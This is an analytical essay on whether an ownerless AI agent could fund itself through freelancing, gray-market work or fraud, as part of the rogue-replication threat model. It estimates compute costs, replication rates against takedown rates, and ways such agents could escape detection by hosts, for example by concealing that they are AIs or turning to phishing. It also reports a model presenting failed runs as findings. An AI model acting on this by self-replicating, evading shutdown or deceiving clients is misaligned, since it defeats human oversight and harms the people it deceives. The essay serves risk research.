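# Honest Work, Gray-Market Income and Fraud as Ways for an Autonomous AI to Pay for Itself

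## What would an AI with no owner have to pay for, and what counts as honest income?

A self-sustaining AI is an AI agent that pays its running costs from its own income, with no human sponsor. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a payment account, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. Agents are common in 2026, but normally a person or company opens their accounts, pays for their computing, and can shut them down by stopping payment.

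AI safety researchers study AIs with no owner because of a scenario they call rogue replication, in which AI agents run outside anyone's control, earn or take money, buy computing power and copy themselves. Such agents could steal, but in some threat models they might not need to, because an AI that can write software or find security flaws could sell that work. The usual suggestions for income are freelancing, bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws in their software), crypto trading and mass-produced web content. Whether any of these could keep an AI running depends first on how much it costs to run.

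### An agent with a wallet and no sponsor

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could come to pay its own way and sorts agents into four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money. At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue covers its costs. A Level 3 agent can also start copies of itself on new machines, so shutting down one machine no longer stops it. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and strategies as conditions change. An AI needs to reach only Level 2 to sustain itself, but at that level it still depends on a particular host or account, and anyone who shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has.

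An AI with no owner would most likely keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. A bank account belongs to a named person or company, and Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that current agents have no legal identity of their own, cannot hold assets and cannot receive payments directly. A wallet needs no name, and any person or program with its secret key can spend from it. Qu and colleagues add that some sellers of computing already take cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models. In principle, an agent could receive a payment and spend it on its own upkeep without using a bank.

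A developer might still take a share. Qu and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, all copies of an agent draw on a wallet shared with the developer. In the other, each copy passes on part of its surplus as a kind of tax. They expect both arrangements to appear sooner than fully independent wallets, because both pay the developer. An ownerless AI has a fully independent wallet, so it keeps what it earns, but nobody adds money when the wallet runs low.

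### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the threshold for Level 2 as an inequality:

**E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry**

R is revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, or average. The right-hand side adds up the costs over the same period. C_inf is the cost of inference, the computing time the model uses to read and write. C_tool covers outside services the agent uses, such as a search service or a second language model. C_cloud is the rent for servers and storage. C_tx is the fee for moving cryptocurrency. C_retry is the cost of failed attempts, mostly for computing.

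An agent that runs its model on a rented server pays for inference through the server bill, so the sum should include that expense only once. The sum has no separate term for a freelance platform's commission, so it is simplest to count revenue after commission and refunds.

An agent can satisfy the inequality and still go broke, because the inequality concerns averages. Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and lives on $300 jobs that arrive at random, one every 30 days on average. Its average income exactly covers its costs, but in about 37 percent of 30-day periods no job arrives, and an agent that began such a period with no money would lose its server. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent keep reserves to absorb failures and swings in income.

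### Renting a model or holding the weights

The agent's largest expense depends on how it gets access to a model. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Makers of closed models keep that file on their own machines. The customer sends text, and the company runs the model and charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for the company's most capable generally available model.

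Renting in this way takes almost no capital, but it leaves control with the seller. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it automatically routes many flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, disappeared for a time before the company restored it. A seller can also run out of computing capacity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

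The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights, and anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own systems. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models were the five most used on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If an agent has its own copy of the weights, the developer cannot withdraw that copy or monitor what the agent does with it. But a capable model needs a server with several GPUs, the specialized chips that run AI, and the company that rents out the server can close the agent's account.

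As a middle course, an agent could use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access by the token. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison of open-weight models, lists more than two dozen such hosts for one popular model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An agent that lost its account with one host could look for the same model at another.

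### Three budgets

"Self-sustaining" could describe a hobby project or an operation the size of a large company, so we define three levels of spending.

The first is $10 a day. This is an unmetered estimate from *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a 2026 funding proposal by someone who had given an agent a wallet and a server. Current prices suggest that it is realistic. Nebius, a large cloud company, offers small servers without GPUs from $0.06 an hour in its *AI Cloud pricing*, or $1.44 a day, which leaves $8.56 for a model. The hosting company DeepInfra sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. If the agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, ten million read and one million written cost 10 × $0.30 + $1.20 = $4.20, so $8.56 buys about 20 million tokens of reading and 2 million of writing. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices, the same bundle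 costs $120, and $8.56 buys roughly 700,000 read and 70,000 written. Both sellers charge less for text they have recently processed, so a careful agent could stretch these amounts. $10 a day therefore supports a busy agent on a good open-weight model, or a rather idle one on a leading closed model.

The second budget pays for one capable open-weight model running all day on a server that the agent rents for itself. DeepSeek gives the size of V4.1 Flash as 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A setup guide, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, puts the file at about 511 gigabytes and the GPU memory it needs at 614, which includes a margin. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes and so holds the model comfortably. Nebius charged $5.40 per H200 per hour in late November 2026:

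8 chips × $5.40 × 24 hours = $1,036.80 a day

The model can also run on four chips if part of it moves to ordinary memory, which would halve the bill. A stronger model would cost more. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 points on its index of model intelligence and gives 46 to the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters. For the earlier Kimi K3, which is the same size, vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for at least eight chips of Nvidia's newest generation. The rental company Runpod describes running it on a single server with eight B300 chips for a small number of simultaneous users. At Nebius's rate of $9.50 an hour per B300, that server costs $1,824 a day.

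These are one company's list prices, and prices vary across the market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28, somewhat above the Nebius rate. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in October, well above the $2.74 transaction price in its title, while Nebius was asking $4.50. An agent willing to lose its server at short notice could pay far less. Nebius rents interruptible H200s from $0.79 an hour, so the eight-chip server would cost about $152 a day whenever that lowest rate was available.

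Costs can also rise soon after an agent has learned to cover them. Nebius increased its H200 price by 20 percent on October 1, 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. That raised the cost of the same server from $864 a day to $1,036.80. At times, an agent may be unable to rent GPUs even if it has the money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out across all GPU types in early 2026.

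The private server is poor value for a single agent doing one job at a time. At DeepInfra's prices, $1,036.80 a day would buy about 2.5 billion tokens of reading and 247 million of writing, or about 2,900 written tokens per second. One agent working on one task uses far fewer. The extra money buys independence from the companies that sell models by the token, but the server makes commercial sense only if the agent keeps it busy with many jobs at once.

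An agent with its own weights can at least stop and start. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-sufficiency is too hard by arguing that an agent could operate intermittently and need not be profitable at everything or all the time. Keeping the DeepSeek file in Nebius' standard storage costs about $7 a month. With a small server at $1.44 a day to watch for work, the agent could rent GPUs only when it had a paying job, provided that some were available.

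The third budget is for a thousand copies, each with its own weights on its own server. At $1,036.80 a day each, they would cost a little over $1 million a day. This is an upper figure because one server can run many agents at once. In a test on agentic coding work, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* recorded 6,083 tokens per second on each chip while every user received 50 per second. A thousand small agents buying tokens from hosting companies would cost only $10,000 a day. The version with separate servers matters most for rogue replication, since no single host or model seller could switch off more than a part of it.

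| Budget | What it pays for | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent | A small server and a model rented by the token | $10 | $3,650 |
| Own weights | One open-weight model on eight H200s | $1,037 | about $378,000 |
| A thousand copies | A thousand such servers | about $1.04 million | about $378 million |

Getting from the second budget to the third requires a profit. A copy that earns 10 percent more than its server costs would need 70 days to save a week's rent for another copy. Reaching a thousand copies takes about ten doublings, so growth at this pace would take close to two years, and every new copy would have to find equally profitable work within its first week. Doubling the margin would halve the time.

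### Honest, gray-market and fraudulent income

A dollar counts the same toward E[R] whether the agent earned it or stole it, so we have to separate the sources of income before comparing them. Two tests distinguish most of them. Does the payer get what the two sides agreed on? Does the earner tell the truth about itself and follow the platform's rules?

Honest income passes both tests. Gray-market income passes only the first, because the payer receives something of real value but the earner has broken platform rules or hidden that it is an AI. Fraud fails the first test because the earner deceives the victim, who does not get what they thought they were paying for.

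Consider a shop owner who offers $300 on a freelance platform for the repair of a checkout page. An AI agent takes the job through a profile with an invented name and work history. It delivers good code on time, the page works, and the owner is satisfied. The owner got the agreed repair, and the earner lied about who it was, so the $300 is gray-market income. Had the same agent said that it was an AI, on a platform that admits AI sellers, the identical code would have earned honest money. Had it taken the payment with no intention of delivering anything, that would be fraud. (The legal standing of good work under a false name is a separate matter.)

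Whether income is gray-market or fraudulent can depend on the terms of the job. If the owner had asked specifically for a human programmer, perhaps because the page handles customers' card details and someone must answer for mistakes, a human was part of what the owner agreed to pay for, and working code would not make up for the lie. An agent that is open about being an AI and follows every rule but delivers code that does not work has deceived nobody. It still owes a refund, and the wasted computing belongs under C_retry.

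With other kinds of income, the payer is less obvious. In trading, it is the party on the other side of the trade. On a website funded by advertising, it is the advertiser, who pays for the attention of real people, so faking visits would be fraud even if every article on the site were accurate.

Qu and colleagues draw these lines differently, using "gray-market" for a group of activities that includes phishing, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money. By the two tests, phishing is fraud. Whichever label is used, their concern is that an agent that adjusts its behavior to whatever brings in revenue may find that illicit work pays much better than permitted work, and drift toward it without its developer intending this. They expect good alignment training to make such drift less likely, but not to rule it out.

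## Why do some researchers expect legal work to be enough?

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which lists nine dangerous capabilities that AI developers should test for. One of them, self-proliferation, includes earning money without human help and spending it on cloud computing to run many other AI systems. Their two examples of how a model might earn money were crowdwork, which is small online jobs paid by the piece, and extortion with ransomware. They did not say which would bring in more.

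Later writers kept the outline, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists making money first among the requirements for autonomous replication. But the case for legal work rests on several separate claims, and listing them makes the case easier to judge.

### Five premises

1. AI models can do work that people pay for online.
2. Clients and platforms often cannot tell that an AI did it.
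3. The payment can reach an account or wallet that the AI controls.
4. The income exceeds the AI's running costs.
5. The surplus buys more copies, which earn money in turn.

An AI that can find work, get paid and make a profit can keep itself running without an owner and without stealing. If the profit also paid for copies, the copies would multiply until paid work ran short or people shut them down faster than they could replace themselves.

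Qu and colleagues support the claim that models can do paid work by pointing to agents that completed freelance projects from Upwork. They also cite a developer who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That income would pay for the $10-a-day agent almost three times over, but would cover less than 3 percent of the weekly server bill for an agent running its own open-weight model.

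The claim about concealment has much less support. Shevlane and colleagues list impersonating a human as one of the dangerous deception skills to test for, but they do not report that models can do it. An AI that says what it is does not need this skill, but it does need clients who will knowingly hire an AI with no person or company behind it. Qu and colleagues offer no evidence on how many would.

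Qu and colleagues' argument relies on agents being paid through cryptocurrency wallets, which nobody can disable. New payment systems, such as Google's AP2, could also let software authorize payments without a person involved. Qu and colleagues concede that agents have serious difficulty using ordinary banks, which most clients use. Grey and Segerie named identity checks as one of the few remaining gaps in models' ability to replicate.

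*Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying themselves, argues that agents should be competitive at any task within their abilities because they can afford to work for much less than a human. In a diagram by Qu and colleagues, an agent earns $5, perhaps for designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs. At that ratio, an agent with a steady supply of such jobs would save enough in about 30 hours to run a second agent for a week. If it earned only 10 percent more than its running costs, this would take 70 days. The figures are only illustrative, though, and a client who could get the same poster from an AI for $0.75 would have little reason to pay $5.

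Copying an agent may cost almost nothing. Agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, usually rent their model from a seller, and only about 50 kilobytes of text files make each one distinct. *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent can upload those files to another server in about a second, so nearly all the cost of a copy is its upkeep. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy servers and multiply after a human launches the first one. The agents ran on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers, which tested the software and its economic rules but could not show whether real customers would pay enough.

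The table lists where we test each premise. Crypto trading appears only under profit, since a trader has no client to satisfy or deceive.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| AI can do paid work | Freelancing; bug bounties; mass-produced content |
| Clients and platforms cannot tell | Freelancing; identity and payment checks |
| Payment can reach the AI | Identity and payment checks |
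| Income exceeds costs | Freelancing; bug bounties; crypto trading; mass-produced content; competition from other users of the same AI; experiments with agents told to earn money |
| The surplus buys copies | Competition from other users of the same AI; the final comparison with fraud |

### From one agent to many

An agent that covers its costs is at Level 2 of Qu and colleagues' four levels. Once it starts copying itself, at Level 3, survival depends on a race:

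**λ_spawn > λ_takedown**

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut copies down. The population shrinks if the average copy disappears before it pays for a replacement.

At Level 4, the agent also adapts, because platforms change their rules and profitable niches close. It tracks its profits, failures and account bans. When results worsen, it proposes a change to its own tools or strategy, tests the change in isolation, deploys it, and reverses it if it does not help.

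Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility, mainly because the parts already exist. Agents can complete large projects with little guidance. Anthropic's agents, for example, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. OpenClaw users have already set agents to trading and freelancing, and software can order servers from cloud companies. Running costs are also falling. The developer of one model, MiniMax M2.5, reported that it costs about a dollar an hour to run.

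Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that abilities which work separately may not work together, and they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. They cited a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Long jobs are difficult because an agent builds on its earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may also lose abilities it used to have. Researchers also lacked a thorough benchmark that counted both an agent's revenue and its costs, which matters because an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it.

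Some developers had already built agents with their own wallets, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues observe that most of these projects depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a meme coin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend). A change in one platform's policy could end that income.

They also answer several objections. They argue that some developers would build an agent they could not control because an independent agent is less exposed to account suspensions and so may earn them more, and that other people would release one simply as an experiment. They accept that cloud companies and governments could make such agents rarer, but doubt that anyone could eliminate them, since an agent can spread across companies and countries. They argue that legal liability would not deter people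 who hide their identity or do not care about the risk. In response to the suggestion that a few such agents would hardly matter, they note that early malware also looked like a fringe problem.

Most of these replies defend the claim that some self-sustaining agents will exist, which a single agent with one loyal client would prove. Rogue replication is much more demanding, because a thousand copies need roughly a thousand times as much paid work as one.

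### What the UK government's tests found

The British government has measured some of the necessary skills. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, which has 20 tests of abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

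The 11 tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Models did best at the early steps of obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves and maintain access. This pattern fits the argument about income fairly well, since an AI can pay for itself without the later steps.

However, the institute warns that the tests are simplified and that passing them does not guarantee success in the real world. A real agent would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of five steps and no second attempts, it would complete all five about 8 percent of the time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model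 could replicate itself or would try to without instructions.

The tests also provide little evidence about profit, since an agent that can obtain money once may still spend more than it earns over a month. RepliBench also covers passing the identity checks that guard financial services. An AI with no owner can pass a real check only by posing as someone else, so any money it earned through the resulting account would be gray-market income at best.

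These results are more than a year old, and models have improved since. Anthropic later issued a warning, which the Otago Daily Times covered in October 2026 in *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*.

### Earnings that nobody reports

Fraud victims may report their losses to a bank or the police, and those cases may enter the crime statistics. A shop owner who pays an AI to fix a checkout page has nothing to report, so an AI that supported itself through such repairs would not appear in any count of frauds. A low number of known AI frauds would therefore be weak evidence that AIs cannot raise money, which is the main reason to study legal work separately.

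Hosting companies might not notice such an AI either. *Personality self-replicators* argues that an agent is unlikely to stand out if it does no visible harm and nothing flagrantly illegal. It uses few resources, and to its host it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. Even a client who knows the seller is an AI usually cannot tell whether anyone owns it.

An agent that nobody is looking for also has more time to multiply. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a scamming agent can pay for a new copy every 20 days, but investigators shut down the average copy after 15. A freelancing agent needs 70 days to pay for a copy, but the average one lasts a year. The scammers earn far more per day but still die out, because the average copy is shut down before it can pay for a replacement. The freelancers multiply for as long as there is work, so the lower income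 could support more copies.

The fictional *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a similar pressure. In its scenario for November 2026, 70 percent of rogue AIs exist to earn money, by legal and illegal means. Governments and AI companies pursue the most harmful AIs first, and many of those fail to hide their activity. Grey and Segerie argue more generally that copies that earn more efficiently or evade detection better would displace the others.

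An agent that does harmless work can still be noticed. A freelance platform can close its account, and a dissatisfied client can dispute a payment. *Personality self-replicators* proposes that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent requests to language models, and that financial companies consider stricter identity checks for suspected agents. But companies would find it hard to tell agents with no owner from the many lawful agents that behave the same way.

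### The case for fraud

The rival view is that an AI with no owner would be more likely to turn to fraud, because fraud doesn't require a reputation or repeat customers. A new freelancer starts without reviews, and an agent loses any it has earned if the platform closes its account. A fraudster has to deceive each victim only once, can use a disposable name, and never has to deliver any work. This is a considerable advantage for an agent that could lose its server or accounts on any day.

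Some writers who think agents could earn money legally also expect many agents to break the law. *Personality self-replicators* lists cryptocurrency scams and phishing among the most foreseeable harms from agents that spread, and in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* many rogue AIs resort to illegal methods. Qu and colleagues also worry that agents might drift toward illicit income. Safety training may keep some agents from breaking the law, but the AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. An AI with no owner could run open-weight models for itself more easily than any others.

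An AI that commits fraud doesn't need to do good work, but it still has to get the stolen money into an account or wallet it controls, and the money has to exceed its running costs. Victims, unlike satisfied clients, also have a strong reason to try to get their money back.

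## Could it live on freelance coding and writing?

Freelancing is the most direct test of whether AI models can do paid work, because clients have already priced each job. The 2.5 percent success rate that Qu and colleagues cited comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that researchers give to AI agents. By November 2026 the best score had reached 41.3 percent, high enough that an agent might well cover its computing bill if clients kept hiring it.

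### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The jobs include five short animations of a new set of earbuds, a browser game, and furniture plans for an apartment. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. Together the projects cost $143,991.

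An agent receives the brief and the files and submits its work without asking questions. Three people then compare this work with the professional's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority judges the AI's work at least as good. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, and the researchers rechecked every success.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
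|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first agents often failed in crude ways. One made an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and nearly 18 percent of deliverables had corrupted files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July the agents had better models and a better setup. The center, which runs the index with Scale AI, gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work and sent it back for changes.

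Some early coverage, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent. US export controls had by then interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects.

For November, Anthropic lists a success rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 of 240 projects. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.3 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent and Fable 5.1 at 17.9 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has no score. An agent that lost access to Fable 5.2 and switched to the next-best model listed would therefore succeed about half as often.

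### What one attempt earns and costs

An agent pays for computing whether or not the client accepts the result. An attempt is worth making, on average, if

**s × P ≥ C**

where s is the chance of acceptance, P is the price of the job and C is the cost of the attempt. Dividing $143,991 by 240 gives a mean price of $600, so the two Fable models would earn:

Fable 5: 0.158 × $600 = $95 per attempt

Fable 5.2: 0.413 × $600 = $248 per attempt

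The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, $55 more than the model would have earned per attempt. The center set that cap high enough for most projects to finish below it, so average spending was lower. Fable 5 would have broken even if it used 63 percent of its allowance. Opus 4.8 had a cap of $50 and succeeded on 8.3 percent of projects. At the mean project price, it would have earned $50 per attempt, as much as its cap, so it could hardly have lost money on computing.

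Anthropic doesn't report what Fable 5.2 spent on the index, only that it ran at "high" effort, which is not the model's top setting. With the same $150 cap, it would have earned an average of at least $98 more per attempt than it spent. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a different test, Artificial Analysis' intelligence index. A freelance project that takes a professional several days would probably cost the model more.

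Long projects cost less than they would at standard token prices, because much of the text an agent processes is its own earlier work. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text its servers have recently processed and $8 for new text. At Anthropic's rates, $150 would let an agent write 2 million tokens, read 5 million new ones and reread 150 million.

The income side is shakier, since a few expensive jobs raise the mean. The costliest project was worth $22,500, almost a sixth of the total value of the index. Mazeika and colleagues report a median of $200, which is a better guide to what a newcomer might be offered. (Their own mean is $632.60, probably because about 5 percent of the projects have no recorded price and they left those out.)

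Agents may also succeed mostly on the cheaper jobs. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only 1.2 percent of the money. It made $1,720 from six projects, an average of $287 each. Newer models may not have this weakness. In July the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer, and longer projects generally pay more.

Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers who had, on average, completed 89 earlier jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364 there. That gives another estimate of freelance pay, about $263 per job.

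| Price per project | Fable 5 earns per attempt | Fable 5.2 earns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (mean of the index) | $95 | $248 |
| $287 (mean of Manus' successes) | $45 | $118 |
| $263 (recruited freelancers' earlier jobs) | $41 | $108 |
| $200 (median of the index) | $32 | $83 |

At the median price, an agent using Fable 5.2 would lose money if each attempt cost $150 and make money if each cost $26.54. Either way, it would need savings. A $150 attempt uses 15 days of the $10-a-day budget, and an agent with a 41.3 percent success rate has a one-in-five chance of failing three times in a row.

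In the older results, from 2025, an average attempt cost $2.34. The six agents in the main comparison earned about $4.00 per attempt on average, and Manus earned $7.17. If the $2.34 is typical of each agent, four of the six covered their computing costs on paper, even though each failed more than 97 percent of the time. But Manus would have failed 39 clients for each one it satisfied, and no freelancer could stay in business that way.

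### Getting hired and staying hired

The Remote Labor Index starts with a complete brief and ends with an evaluation of the finished files. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, joining a team or using the client's live systems. A real freelancer has to win the job first, and may have to revise the work, pay the platform a commission and refund an unhappy client.

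As a made-up example, suppose an agent using Fable 5.2 sends 20 proposals at $0.50 each to win one $200 job. The platform keeps 10 percent of any payment, and revisions cost an average of $10 in computing. A client who rejects the work pays nothing.

0.413 × $200 × 0.90 − $10 − $10 = $54

That leaves $54 to spend on the work, down from $83. For a $600 job, the same deductions leave $203. An agent with a good supply of $600 jobs could afford these costs.

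Its reputation is a bigger problem. A new seller with a 41.3 percent success rate has a 7 percent chance of satisfying all its first three clients and a 63 percent chance of failing at least two of them. Bad reviews would then make it harder to win the next job, so it might need to send 50 or 100 proposals instead of 20.

The agent could protect its reputation by checking its work and handing over only what seems good enough, but a test by the Center for AI Safety suggests that its checks would be too lenient. The center tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The AI judge approved 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while people approved 8.3 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9 and 6.25 percent.

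Even if the AI judge had passed every project that people approved, only 44 percent of the Opus 4.8 work it passed would have been acceptable, and 35 percent for GPT-5.5. That is far better than submitting everything, but more than half of the clients who received work would still have been unhappy, and the other clients would have received nothing. A newer model may judge its own work better, and an agent can also turn down the kinds of jobs it has failed at before.

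An agent's mistakes may also be hard for the client to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The pictures looked good, but they came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client might well have paid without opening the 3D file. If the agent had knowingly passed off the pictures as renderings of the 3D model, that would have been fraud.

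Conversation with clients could help an agent as well as hurt it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that human workers usually get feedback as they work, whereas these tests allow only one submission. If a client said the logo was too small, the agent could easily fix it and turn a failure into a success. The 41.3 percent may therefore understate how many clients would end up satisfied, at least among those willing to explain what is wrong.

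All these sums depend on the agent having an account to sell from. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had verified accounts, which an AI with no owner would find hard to get honestly.

### A more demanding employer

Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. The tasks require more background knowledge than a typical freelance brief, and the people who would have to use the results grade them.

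Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

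The mistakes were sometimes serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

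Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Yet Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on two-fifths of the freelance projects.

The two results are compatible. Epoch has specific requirements and counts a task as automated only when the output meets all of them. A freelance client with a small budget may accept less. But an agent trying to live on a few regular clients would face a standard closer to Epoch's, because regular clients have their own style and expect a contractor to learn it.

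In February, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. They expected people to delegate more of their work to AI and spend more time planning it and checking the results. That would help freelancers who use AI, but an AI with no owner has no human partner to plan and check its work. It must do both itself or leave them to the client, who will want a lower price.

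### Coding

The Remote Labor Index leans toward design, video and other visual work, so it probably understates what an agent could earn as a programmer. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the parts of a website that visitors do not see), as well as mobile and desktop development, because judges could not easily inspect the results in a web browser. They also note that Upwork's jobs include more software work than its list of categories suggests.

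OpenAI had tested freelance programming earlier in 2025 with *SWE-Lancer*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues. It contains more than 1,400 Upwork jobs that paid $1 million in total, all for the expense-software company Expensify. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some, the model wrote code, and automated tests checked whether the software worked. In others, it acted as a manager and picked the best of several proposals. The leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2 percent of the coding jobs in the public part of the test. Across both kinds of job in that part, it would have earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800.

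Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, two newer tests of agents' programming. We can't use these scores to estimate how much of SWE-Lancer's $1 million the model would earn today, because the problems are different and the scores don't measure money earned. But they make it likely that a current agent could complete many of the small repairs that clients post.

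Programming also suits an agent working alone because the agent can often run its code and see whether it works. Many of the failures that Mazeika and colleagues saw in 2025 came from agents that could not check a video or a 3D model and so did not notice their mistakes. Tests do not catch everything, but an agent that runs them will disappoint fewer clients than one that has to guess how an animation looks.

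The $300 checkout repair from the first section would still be hard to get. The shop owner has to give a stranger access to a live website that handles customers' money, and may want to talk first. SWE-Lancer avoided this problem by giving the model a copy of the code, and the Remote Labor Index excludes such jobs. An agent without references might do better with self-contained work, such as an interactive chart or a script that cleans up a spreadsheet, which the client can try before relying on it.

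Demand for some technical work may be growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But clients who commission those projects probably know what an AI can do for them directly and what it costs.

### Writing

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing from the index because AI could already complete many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. They also left out business writing and sales copy. In the remaining projects, report writing was among the tasks agents did well. These results suggest that an AI can produce much of the ordinary text that people once hired freelancers to write.

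GDPval, an OpenAI test, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. One task is to reply to someone who wrote to a government agency about a savings plan. Experts compare the AI's answer with a professional's without a fixed checklist. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, they rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as equal or better 74 percent of the time. At that rate, an AI freelancer would have about a 40 percent chance of satisfying all of its first three clients, compared with 7 percent for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison favors the writer because GDPval supplies all the necessary information and has no client who changes the brief halfway through.

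Models do much worse at writing that depends on original analysis. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyze data and write an article good enough to publish. The result looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems with style and accuracy that the researcher would have preferred to start again. The researcher put the chance of an AI succeeding by the end of 2026 at 5 percent, even with two rounds of comments from staff. The short research articles in Epoch's October test came from much newer models but also fell below Epoch's standard.

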